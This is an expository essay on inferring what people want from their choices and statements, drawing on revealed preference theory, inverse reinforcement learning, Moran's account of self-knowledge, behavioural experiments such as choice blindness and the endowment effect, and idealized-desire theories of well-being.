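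Defenders of the modern theory answer that they never denied people have such motives, and that their utility functions summarise choices, whatever lies behind them. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, accepts that this answers part of Sen's criticism, but thinks the criticism still holds outside consumer choice and markets. One reason is that preferences can be incomplete. A woman who is unable to rank two job offers may still have to take one, and anyone who infers a preference from her decision will wrongly conclude that she ranked them.

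### One pattern of behaviour, many possible goals

So far, the buyer has been at least roughly rational. Real people make mistakes, and their choices in experiments often conflict, so an observer has to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone can't determine both. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries to infer someone's goals from what they do.

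One model describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores how much she wants each action in each situation. The planner, which includes all her biases and blunders, turns R into her behaviour, called her policy π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees π and has to work backwards to p and R.

The trouble is that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Three extreme pairs all fit Mara's evenings:

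| What she wants | How she plans | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 for whatever she in fact does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Always picks the highest score | Exactly what Mara does |
| Scores −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the lowest score | Exactly what Mara does |
| Scores 0 for everything | Ignores the scores and follows a fixed routine | Exactly what Mara does |

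In the first row, Mara is perfectly rational and every video was what she wanted. In the second, she has the opposite goal and is perfectly irrational, so she chooses wrongly every time. In the third, she wants nothing in particular. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer wouldn't help. Caution doesn't help much either, because whatever a would-be helper does, Mara could have a goal for which the loss is at least half the worst loss anyone could cause her.

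#### Why simplicity does not help

An obvious reply is that these descriptions are absurd and we should prefer the simplest one that fits. Scientists routinely do this when they draw a smooth curve through points on a graph, although endless other curves would fit the same points. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of each pair by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it.

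Unfortunately, the absurd pairs are among the simplest. Any pair that fits Mara must be able to generate her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each of the three pairs above needs only that program and a line or two more, such as "score 1 for doing this", so all three are close to the minimum length.

A realistic account of Mara probably needs much more, because it would have to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. This part of their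 case is a conjecture, since nobody has defined a realistic account exactly.

Even if the realistic account were simple, we could reverse all its scores and have the planner aim for the lowest score instead of the highest. The behaviour would be the same, and the program would be hardly any longer. So we can't determine by favouring simpler accounts whether Mara wants what she seems to want or the exact opposite.

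The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true account of Mara is a single character, but only if they already knew that account. Another suggestion is to require the goal and the planner to be about equally complex, which rules out the three extreme pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one could then describe Mara as perfectly rational in some situations and as following a routine in the rest, dividing the complexity between goal and planner to meet the requirement.

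#### What has to be added

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker hand in which Alice could have either of two exactly opposite goals and would call in both cases. She is playing against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens, which only a pair of tens in his hand would beat. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold both tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think from his confidence that he has them, and want to flatter him by losing.

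If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates Bob's cards from the odds or from his manner, and whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose. Even then, we would be trusting that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that, and brains don't have labelled variables. In practice we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. This is a good test only if we assume that she then acts sensibly on what she wants.

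Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. These assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply them. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when she is being foolish. Two candidates are that people usually regret their mistakes, and that they come closest to doing what they want when they know the facts and have time to think. An observer who relies on regret trusts Mara's feelings to show which evenings were mistakes, while one who relies on her considered choices trusts her reflection. The two observers could easily reach different conclusions about the videos.

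Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption. The comparison is helpful but conflates two problems. What Mara wants is a fact about her, even if her behaviour doesn't establish it. If we learned that fact, we would still need a reason to think she ought to have what she wants, which is the step that worried Hume.

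### From "she chose it" to "it is good for her"

Concluding from Mara's 24 evenings of videos that videos are good for her takes two inferences. The first is from her choices to a preference for videos, and the second is from that preference to videos being better for her than the alternatives. The examples of the wasabi, the last apple and the poker hand are problems for the first inference. The example of the man who visits his uncle is a problem for the second, because he may know all the facts, choose exactly as he means to, and still be worse off.

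If an economist closed both gaps by definition, using "prefers" to mean "chooses" and "better for her" to mean "preferred by her", nobody could ever make a choice that was bad for them. The wasabi would have been good for Sam, but saying so would mean only that she chose to eat it. The claim that something is good for a person has to mean more than that if it is to give anyone a reason to provide it.

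The most common way to connect what people choose with what is good for them is to say that they usually know best. This assumes that people are well informed, which is more plausible when someone buys fruit she has eaten all her life than when someone decides whether to have a first child. It also requires a view of what people are judging when they judge what is good for them. A hedonist will say it is how pleasant their lives will be, while a subjectivist will say it is what they would want after deliberating well.

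A different reason to give people what they choose is that they have a right to run their own lives. They have this right even if they choose badly. A grocer can sell the woman her expensive plums because it is her money and her dinner, without supposing that she would be worse off with peaches.

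## How well people know what they want

When a shopper's purchases leave it unclear what she wants, the obvious way to find out is to ask her. People generally accept what others say about their own wants. If a guest says she would like tea, it would be strange to tell her that she really wants coffee, though it would be normal to correct her about when the last bus leaves. Philosophers call this special standing of a person's own word on what they think, feel or want first-person authority. They disagree about what gives people this authority, and so about how much of it remains when psychologists find that people are wrong about their own preferences.

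### Reporting a desire and making up one's mind

On one account, the guest already has a desire for tea, and she looks inward and reports it. Others should believe her because she is better placed than they are to observe her own mind. Her authority is that of a good witness, so better evidence could in principle overrule her. Schwitzgebel's doubts about introspection also apply to this account.

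The American philosopher Richard Moran defends a different account in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He builds on Gareth Evans's remark that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about the state of the world, not by searching your mind for a belief. Moran thinks many desires work similarly. If a friend asks a woman whether she wants to go to Lisbon in May, she will think about Lisbon, the cost and who else is going. When she says yes, she is partly deciding, so her answer commits her as well as informing her friend. Nobody else can make that commitment for her, however much they know about her.

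Moran describes a patient who learns from her analyst that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. The evidence convinces her, but when she asks herself whether her parent really abandoned her, she thinks not. She knows about her anger only as another person might, and Moran thinks something is missing from her self-knowledge even though her belief is true.

Moran's account resembles Korsgaard's contrast between deciding what to do and predicting it, and it works best for desires that depend on reasons. A thirsty man doesn't need to consider the merits of water, and Moran accepts that some desires simply come over people. Someone can also judge that a thing is worth wanting and still not want it, as a depressed father may with his daughter's letters. The philosopher Krista Lawlor describes a mother, Katherine, who wonders whether she wants another child. Katherine notices that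 she lingers over her son's outgrown clothes and feels a pang when she sees a baby, and she gradually concludes that she does want one. She seems to have discovered this desire, and listing the advantages of a second child would not have revealed it to her.

Suppose a woman is asked what she wants, and her answer doesn't match what she does or what she says a week later. There are three possible explanations, and their consequences depend on whether she was reporting what she already wanted or deciding what she wanted as she answered.

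| What happened | If her answer was a report | If her answer was a decision |
|---|---|---|
| She misreported a settled preference | She was a poor witness, and better evidence can overrule her | She decided on one thing while still wanting another |
| She formed a preference when someone asked | She had nothing to report yet | This is normal, if she formed it for reasons she accepts |
| Her preference changed | Her answer was right but is now out of date | She changed her mind, or didn't keep to her decision |

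The two accounts differ most over preferences that people form on the spot. These are a serious problem for anyone who thinks of answers as reports. Moran can accept them easily, but his account has trouble if the woman's answer depends on something she wouldn't regard as a reason, such as how long ago she had lunch. It is then hard to say that she made up her mind.

### Defending a choice one did not make

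In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including those they mentioned in an interview afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike.

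Most people explained the choice they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as their real choices. Some gave reasons that fitted only the substituted face, like someone who picks a blonde woman, is shown a dark-haired one, and says he liked her dark hair. Others still had their original choice in mind, and praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling. The researchers called this "choice blindness" and later found it with jam and tea, where people noticed at most a third of the switches.

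These people clearly made up some of their reasons, but they may have noticed more than they reported. Nobody had asked them to mention anything odd, and it is awkward to accuse an experimenter of cheating. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people report more switches when the experimenter seems less reliable.

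*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments that tested whether people notice switches they don't report. Researchers in Tübingen had 64 people choose between pictures on a computer, switched eight pictures for each person, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, 41 people reported 56% of the switches at the time. When told afterwards that there had been switches, they correctly identified 84%, including most of those they had not reported. Ten people had reported no switches at the time. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along with it and given reasons for choosing those pictures.

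This is good evidence that people sometimes notice a switch without reporting it, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. The second experiment used black-and-white faces, and its 23 participants later identified only 29% of the switches they had not reported. Their pupils widened at those switches too, which shows that they reacted to something but not that they knew what it was. In both experiments, people also reported far more switches at the time than Johansson's participants did. In the first, they were guessing which picture had done better in a photography competition, not saying which they liked.

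People are much harder to fool about things they care about. The Tübingen researchers cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of the switches, and others in which people noticed more switches on topics they had strong views about. So choice blindness is weak evidence that people misreport settled preferences, since few of us have a settled preference between two strangers' faces. It is better evidence that people put together reasons when asked. If we treat their answers as reports, people are unreliable about why they chose something, but that is a separate question from whether they know what they want.

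Moran could say that someone who looks at the photograph in her hand and calls the face attractive is sincerely giving her present opinion, and is wrong only about how she reached it. She may even come to prefer that face. In many experiments, people rated some items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. They usually rated the chosen item higher the second time. This could happen even if nobody's preferences changed, because the choice might reveal a slight preference that the first rating had missed. But Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined results from experiments that avoid this problem and found that choosing does change preferences. This is awkward for Moran, because a sleight of hand is no reason to prefer one face to another.

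### Feelings that people predict and feelings that they remember

People often decide what they want by predicting how they will feel. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call this affective forecasting, and have found that people tend to overestimate how strongly an event will affect them and for how long. In a study they published with colleagues in 1998, junior academics expected failing to get tenure to make them much less happy for years. Academics who had been through a tenure decision in the previous few years were about equally happy whether they had succeeded or failed. Wilson and Gilbert think people focus on the event, forget how much else will be going on in their lives, and underestimate how well they will come to terms with a disappointment.

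In a later experiment by Gilbert and Jane Ebert, photography students made two prints and kept one. Some could swap it for the other over the next several days. They later liked their print less than did students who had to decide at once, but other students didn't expect this, and most wanted the chance to swap.

Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the forecasting error comes from how researchers ask the questions. For example, people predict how they will feel about losing an election, but researchers later ask them how they feel in general. People predicted much more accurately when both questions were about the election. Wilson and Gilbert replied that many studies had avoided this confusion and still found the error. The size of the error is therefore uncertain. Villiger's report of the research on transformative choices suggests that it may be no larger for momentous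 events than for familiar ones.

A lecturer may want tenure because she mistakenly thinks failure would ruin her life. If her statement that she wants tenure is a report of her desire, it is still accurate. Her mistake matters more on Moran's account, because there she reaches her answer by judging what tenure is worth. Even then, it matters only to the extent that she wants tenure because of how she expects to feel. She may instead want it so that she can finish a dictionary that will take fifteen years.

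Thinking about reasons can also mislead people about what they want. In a study that Wilson and other colleagues published in 1993, students chose a poster to take home, and some first had to write down why they liked or disliked each one. These students were more likely than the others to choose a humorous poster over an Impressionist painting, and a few weeks later they were less pleased with their choice. Perhaps the appeal of a humorous poster is easier to put into words. Moran can reply that the students weighed their reasons badly, but they were doing more or less what he thinks people do when they ask themselves what they want.

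#### Choosing the longer pain

Memory is an equally uncertain guide. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students do two trials. In the short trial, the students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the researchers slowly warmed the water to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant but hurt most students less. Half of the students did the short trial first. The researchers then told the students that they would do a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

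The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose it. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell at the end of the long trial, 17 chose it, while the other 11 students were almost evenly split. On average, the students correctly judged that the long trial had lasted longer, but rated it as less uncomfortable overall. After comparing the lengths of the trials, one student muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense." In a repeat of the experiment, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial.

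Kahneman and his colleagues explain this by proposing that people judge an episode afterwards mostly by its worst moment and its end, and that its length matters little. They had found the same pattern in patients who rated their pain during colonoscopies lasting between 4 and 69 minutes. A later meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, supports them. It found that the peak and the end have a large effect, stronger than that of duration.

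The students most likely wanted less pain, as nearly everyone does, and misjudged which trial had caused less. Another possible explanation is that they preferred an experience that gets better and accepted 30 seconds of milder pain to have it. But Kahneman and colleagues point out that none of the students mentioned any such advantage. They also doubt that a student whose hand had been in the water for 60 seconds would have left it there if someone had offered him a towel. If the students did misjudge the pain, their remembered utility was a poor guide to their experienced utility, and a record of their discomfort would have helped them choose between the trials better than memory did.

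### What a mug is worth

A settled preference is harder to find behind what people say about a coffee mug. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 Canadian students into three groups. Sellers received a mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices. Buyers said whether they would pay each price with their own money. Choosers had no mug and said whether they would rather have a mug or the cash at each price. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 117 students and left the price tags on the mugs.

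| Median value of the mug | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, price tags on | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since each could go home with either a mug or a given sum of money. But the sellers valued the mugs at least twice as much as the choosers did.

The gap between sellers' and buyers' prices remained when the researchers drew the price at random, so that nobody could gain by misstating what the mug was worth to them, as people do when they bargain. The median seller still wanted $5.75, and the median buyer would pay only $2.25. Two other economists, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler, argued that people had misunderstood the procedure, and reported that the gap disappeared after careful training. However, FORRT's *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, an entry in a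 database of replications, lists a 2015 study by Fehr and colleagues that tried to reproduce their result and still found a gap. Some sellers may also be answering a slightly different question, about what a mug like that should sell for.

Because the researchers assigned the students at random, the groups should have valued the mugs about equally beforehand. Either owning a mug made the sellers want it more, or most students had no particular figure in mind and worked one out based on whether they were buying or selling. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody gave a figure before the sellers received their mugs. In either case, a student couldn't have found a fixed value for the mug by introspection, though she might still have known that she liked it.

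For Moran, what matters is whether the seller would accept "it's already mine" as a reason for her price. She would if the mug had belonged to her grandmother. But it is a poor reason to want twice as much for a mug she received by chance a few minutes ago.

### Hungry now, hungry next week

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later, either fruit or something less healthy, such as a Mars bar or crisps. The researchers approached some people just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and told each person at which of these times the snack would arrive. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

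| | Snack will come in the late afternoon | Snack will come after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose in the late afternoon | 78% | 44% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

People did allow for how hungry they would be. But among those who would get the snack just after lunch, 44% chose an unhealthy one if they were hungry when asked, compared with 26% if they had just eaten. The researchers used the time of day as a stand-in for hunger, so tiredness may have contributed to the difference. Neither hunger nor tiredness today is a reason to want chocolate after lunch next week.

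A week later the researchers came back and let everyone choose again. In each of the four groups, 62% to 82% of those who had asked for fruit now took something unhealthy, while at most 8% of the others switched to fruit. Poor prediction can't be the whole explanation, because people who were equally hungry on both occasions switched too. Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

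This looks like a real change in what people wanted, and both answers may have been accurate when they gave them. But if the first answer was a decision, many of them failed to keep to it. Moran discusses a similar case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a gambler has resolved to stop. The gambler can treat his resolution as a fact about himself and wonder whether it is strong enough to hold. But its only strength is his continuing to stand by it, so he can't rely on it to stop him from gambling. Someone who orders an apple for next Thursday is in the same position. The percentages don't show whether she really wants the apple or the Mars bar, and anyone who says it is the apple is giving more authority to plans than to appetites.

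### When moral preferences move

People might be steadier about matters of life and death than about snacks and mugs. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children they had, how long they had waited and how many years of life they stood to gain. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, and the researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions spread over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in a different layout each time.

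The researchers showed people the same pair of patients several times and measured stability as the share of times each person gave their more common answer. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten would score 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least when almost everything favoured one patient, and more often when some considerations favoured one patient and some the other.

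To find out whether people were also weighing the factors differently, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the predictions of that person's models. The predictions matched slightly less closely as the time between sessions grew. Some people came to rely more heavily on whatever mattered most to them, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each factor.

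When people's answers are unstable, a computer has more trouble predicting them. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. For the least stable people, a network trained on one session usually became less accurate over time. Keswani and colleagues point out that they can't tell from the choices alone whether someone has reconsidered or is just tired. A person who uses fewer factors in the fourth session may have worked out what matters, or may just want to finish quickly.

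The participants were lay people judging imaginary cases, and most had probably never considered how to allocate kidneys. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cites psychological evidence that people in unfamiliar situations develop their preferences as they make decisions. It also distinguishes preferences between particular actions from more general values. Someone may keep believing that equality matters more than efficiency but change her mind about which of two patients this belief favours.

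If the participants' answers are reports, those who wavered over a hard pair were probably trying to report a preference they didn't yet have. If the answers are decisions, why participants changed their answer matters more than the fact that they changed it. A woman who switches to the patient with young children because she has come to think that dependants should count is using her authority over her own view. She isn't using that authority if she switches because it is late, and she would probably agree.

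### What Mara can tell us

While Mara is watching a video, she is probably the best judge of whether she is enjoying it. Her morning ratings are a less reliable record of how much she enjoyed the evening. If her video evenings tend to end at midnight with something dull, she may remember them as worse than they were, and her higher ratings for novels could partly reflect how each kind of evening ends. But she may be rating something besides pleasure, such as whether she is glad to have spent the time that way.

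Her conclusion that she should phone her sister is harder to classify. If she means that she has wanted to phone all along, her evenings are evidence against that, though shyness or an old quarrel could explain them. If she is deciding that the call is worth making, her evenings show only that, like the office workers who ordered fruit, she hasn't yet acted on her decision. She could ask herself again another day, when she is less tired or when her sister has just annoyed her. If her answer depends mostly on her mood, she has less reason to trust it. If she keeps reaching the same conclusion for reasons she still accepts, she can reasonably say that she wants to phone, even on an evening when she watches another video.

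## What a better-informed self would want

Mara keeps putting off the call to her sister, perhaps because she expects a quarrel. If she knew that her sister had been hoping for months to hear from her, she might want to phone tonight. Many philosophers hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew such things. On this view, experience and reason both help correct her wants. She learns what her options would be like by living through something or imagining it vividly, and sound reasoning removes her mistakes about them. Her own corrected wants then settle what is good for her.

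People sometimes want things by mistake. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, adds the opposite case of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if she tasted it. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects to the view that an act is wrong for someone just because she disapproves of it. If her present attitudes could never be wrong, it argues, she would have nothing to gain by reflecting on them.

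### Four versions of the ideal

Richard Brandt, a utilitarian, proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind while nobody praises, blames or pressures her. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him as a child might lose his fear by thinking, whenever he sees a dog, about how rarely they bite. Brandt changes only what the person has in mind and accepts whatever desires remain, so he needs no assumptions about what is worth wanting. Allan Gibbard objected that vivid information can corrupt people. A civil servant who has always refused bribes might start taking them if he kept picturing what the money would buy.

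Peter Railton idealizes the person more than Brandt does, and asks what the idealized person would advise. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of his essays, quotes his thought experiment, in which a person, A, acquires unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself, becoming A+. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself. In one of Railton's examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, who does know, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

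Railton asks what the informed self would advise because the two selves are in different situations. A fully informed Mara would already know Portuguese and have no use for lessons, but she might want the actual Mara to take some. Michael Smith uses Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has lost badly and feels like hitting his opponent with his racket. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands, but he would advise the actual player to leave the court at once, knowing that the actual player would lose control if he went any closer. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) adds that an ideal self can reasonably want someone to acquire a desire only if that person has a rational way to acquire it. This limits the advice to what the ideal self could explain to the actual one.

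*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999; first published in 1989) defines a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. The only ideal condition is that we imagine the thing as fully as possible. To value something, on this account, is to want to want it. Lewis denies that different things would have been valuable if we had been differently disposed, but he admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that they would have been.

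In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith idealizes reasoning as well as knowledge. He argues that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones. She has also examined her desires together, dropping some and adding others until they form a more coherent and unified set. If she wants to help her cousin, her neighbour and a colleague when each is in trouble, she may come to want to help anyone in trouble, because this general desire explains and justifies the three specific ones.

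Smith also believes that fully rational people would all want the same things for anyone in a given situation, and that if they wouldn't, there are no reasons of the kind he describes. This makes him a rationalist, so he has to show that Gibbard's coherent Caligula has reasoned badly. Brandt doesn't have to, because on his theory a cruel man is not irrational if he would still have the same desires after learning every fact.

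### Whether one mind could know every life

These theories extend Mill's test. His judges only had to compare two pleasures, but an ideal advisor may have to compare whole lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that such comparisons are unworkable. For example, someone who has already kissed many people can't experience another kiss as her first, so she can't learn by experience what each of her possible first kisses would have been like.

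The advisor could perhaps forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end, but she would still have to judge the lives from some point of view. If she loved solitude in one life and hated it in another, she could remember both reactions and still not know which to trust. Sobel also suspected that someone with so much experience might find her actual self so pitiful that she would wish that self dead.

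In 1995 Connie Rosati made a related argument, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. A person who chooses peach ice cream over licorice keeps the same tastes, but a person who chooses a life of sympathetic attention to others over a life of determined obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. An advisor would have to change so much between these two lives to appreciate both fully that she would have no settled personality from which to prefer either.

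Rosati doubts that even a coherent advisor would have authority. A tactless woman's advisor, for example, would need empathy that the woman lacks to understand how her remarks hurt her friends. The woman may then care no more about the advisor's wishes than a man who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-loving version of himself would order. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that people's ideals are among their motives. If the woman would like to be kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to the advisor.

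Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, and that the trouble comes from demanding *full* information. A theory could instead require only what a person is capable of knowing. This weaker requirement is enough for many ordinary choices, such as whether to take a job in another town. It doesn't help when a choice changes what the person wants, as it does with transformative experiences. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who would prefer to be single if he married and would prefer to be married if he stayed single. He could know this beforehand and still have no stable preference to consult. A theory can reasonably leave some pairs of lives unranked, but people often most want advice when choosing between such lives.

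### Why correct a desire at all?

Even if an ideal advisor is possible, it isn't obvious why her wishes should count for more than the actual person's. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, raises this problem for subjectivists with the example of a watch. Repairing a watch makes sense only because there is a right time for it to show. If the watch's reading *made* it half past four, a slow watch would be as good as any other. Subjectivists hold that a person's desires make things good for her, so Enoch thinks they have no reason to correct her desires before relying on them. They would have a reason if something else made things good for her, but then they would have abandoned subjectivism.

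A subjectivist might answer that idealized desires give more believable results than actual ones. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, because anyone can keep adding corrections to a theory until its results look right. A better answer is that people do gather facts and picture their options before deciding what is good for them. Enoch replies that they do this because they assume there is something to get right. But he allows subjectivists to say that the ordinary idea of value is confused and to offer idealized desire as a replacement.

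Sobel defends subjectivism by describing a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The researchers would cleanse her palate between samples, vary the order, and make sure she couldn't still taste her toothpaste. They want her to react to the flavours themselves, and they don't need any view about which one she ought to like. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her school sweetheart, not knowing how badly they would get on, wants a marriage unlike the one she would have. If desires determine what is good for people, it makes sense to rely on desires for things as they really are.

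This is a good answer to Enoch, because it doesn't assume that any option is better than another. But it justifies less idealization than most of these theories contain. An accurate idea of what an option would be like doesn't require coherent desires, so Smith needs a separate argument for requiring them. Sobel also accepts that an idealization loses this justification if it can't provide an accurate forecast, and he argued in an earlier paper that nobody could have an accurate forecast for every possible life.

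Some philosophers would rather not idealize people's desires. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy, 1999) argues that people's lives go well when they get what they actually want. A defender of this view can say that the man with the glass of petrol wanted gin all along, so petrol would not have given him what he wanted. The pineapple case is harder to explain this way. Perhaps the person who has never tried pineapple has always wanted to eat things she enjoys, but people can also come to love things that satisfy no desire they had before.

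### Choosing among ideal selves

Different ways of informing the same person could produce different ideal selves. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would change her too. She would call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards she would say that she had understood something. Her ideal self will be an egoist if her idealization includes reading the novel, but may not be otherwise.

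A person could use whichever procedure she now trusts to work out what her ideal self would want. But she may be torn between several, and her opinions about procedures could be as mistaken as her other opinions. She could ask which procedure her ideal self would choose, but she would need a procedure to find out. An ideal self's approval of how she came to be doesn't show that the procedure was good, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would also approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith concludes that people can use imagined selves as advisers but have to decide for themselves how far to trust them.

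In a 2022 paper, Horne accepts that each person has many ideal selves and argues that the actual person may choose among them. One of Horne's examples is an environmentalist who could become a marine biologist, a banker who invests in green technology, or a violent eco-terrorist, each fully informed and coherent. Horne argues that the environmentalist should do what one ideal self recommends, the one she would choose to be if she knew about all of them. That self acts as her trustee. Horne prefers this to letting all the ideal selves vote, because the result of a vote could be so remote from her own thinking that it wouldn't motivate her.

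It seems strange to let her make the final choice if the reason for idealizing was that she is ill-informed and inconsistent. Horne replies that none of the remaining candidates has these faults, so she makes no rational mistake whichever one she chooses. But she chooses using her actual preferences, which may be as unsteady as those of the office workers whose snack orders depended on how recently they had eaten. She is also free to choose the terrorist. Anyone who thinks that would be a mistake needs a standard that doesn't come from her preferences, actual or ideal.

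### Economists and the inner rational agent

Economists faced a similar problem when psychologists found that people's choices depend on how the options are presented. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in *Nudge* (2008), imagine a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, and Thaler and Sunstein think she should arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". They call this a nudge, a change that steers people without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. Many employers nudge their staff to save by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they opt out.

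The customers' choices can't be the standard here, because they change with the display. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, find a different standard in Thaler and Sunstein's book, which calls a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. So Thaler and Sunstein also rely on idealized preferences, and a planner who applies their standard has to purify people's actual preferences.

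Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to assume less. They record what a person chooses from each set of options and the conditions in which he chooses it, such as where the food is. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when he could have had the first. Suppose a customer called Joe makes these choices:

| Options | First option at the front | Second option at the front |
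|---|---|---|
| Cake or apple | Cake | Apple |
| Cake or stale roll | Cake | Cake |
| Apple or stale roll | Apple | Apple |

The director can infer that Joe is better off with the cake or the apple than with the roll, but not whether the cake or the apple is better for him. Bernheim and Rangel would also disregard any choice Joe made when he couldn't properly take in the relevant information. If he took the apple only because he had misread the label on the cake, the director can ignore that choice and rank the cake first. If he understood everything both times, she still can't rank the cake against the apple.

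Infante and colleagues argue that other economists fill such gaps by assuming that each person contains a perfectly rational agent, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They test this idea by imagining SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still find no answer to which is better overall. He may also feel Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front, and he could follow it without breaking any rule of good reasoning. If so, Joe's inconsistent choices need not be mistakes, and correcting the mistakes he does make may still not uncover a hidden preference.

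Choices between gambles raise the same difficulty. In a puzzle devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 but Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

| Gamble | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, ranks gambles by expected value, measuring each prize by its utility to the person rather than in dollars. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0, that of $500,000 be u, and that of $2,500,000 be v. If someone prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then u > 0.1v + 0.89u, so 0.11u > 0.1v. But if she also prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then 0.1v > 0.11u, which contradicts the first preference.

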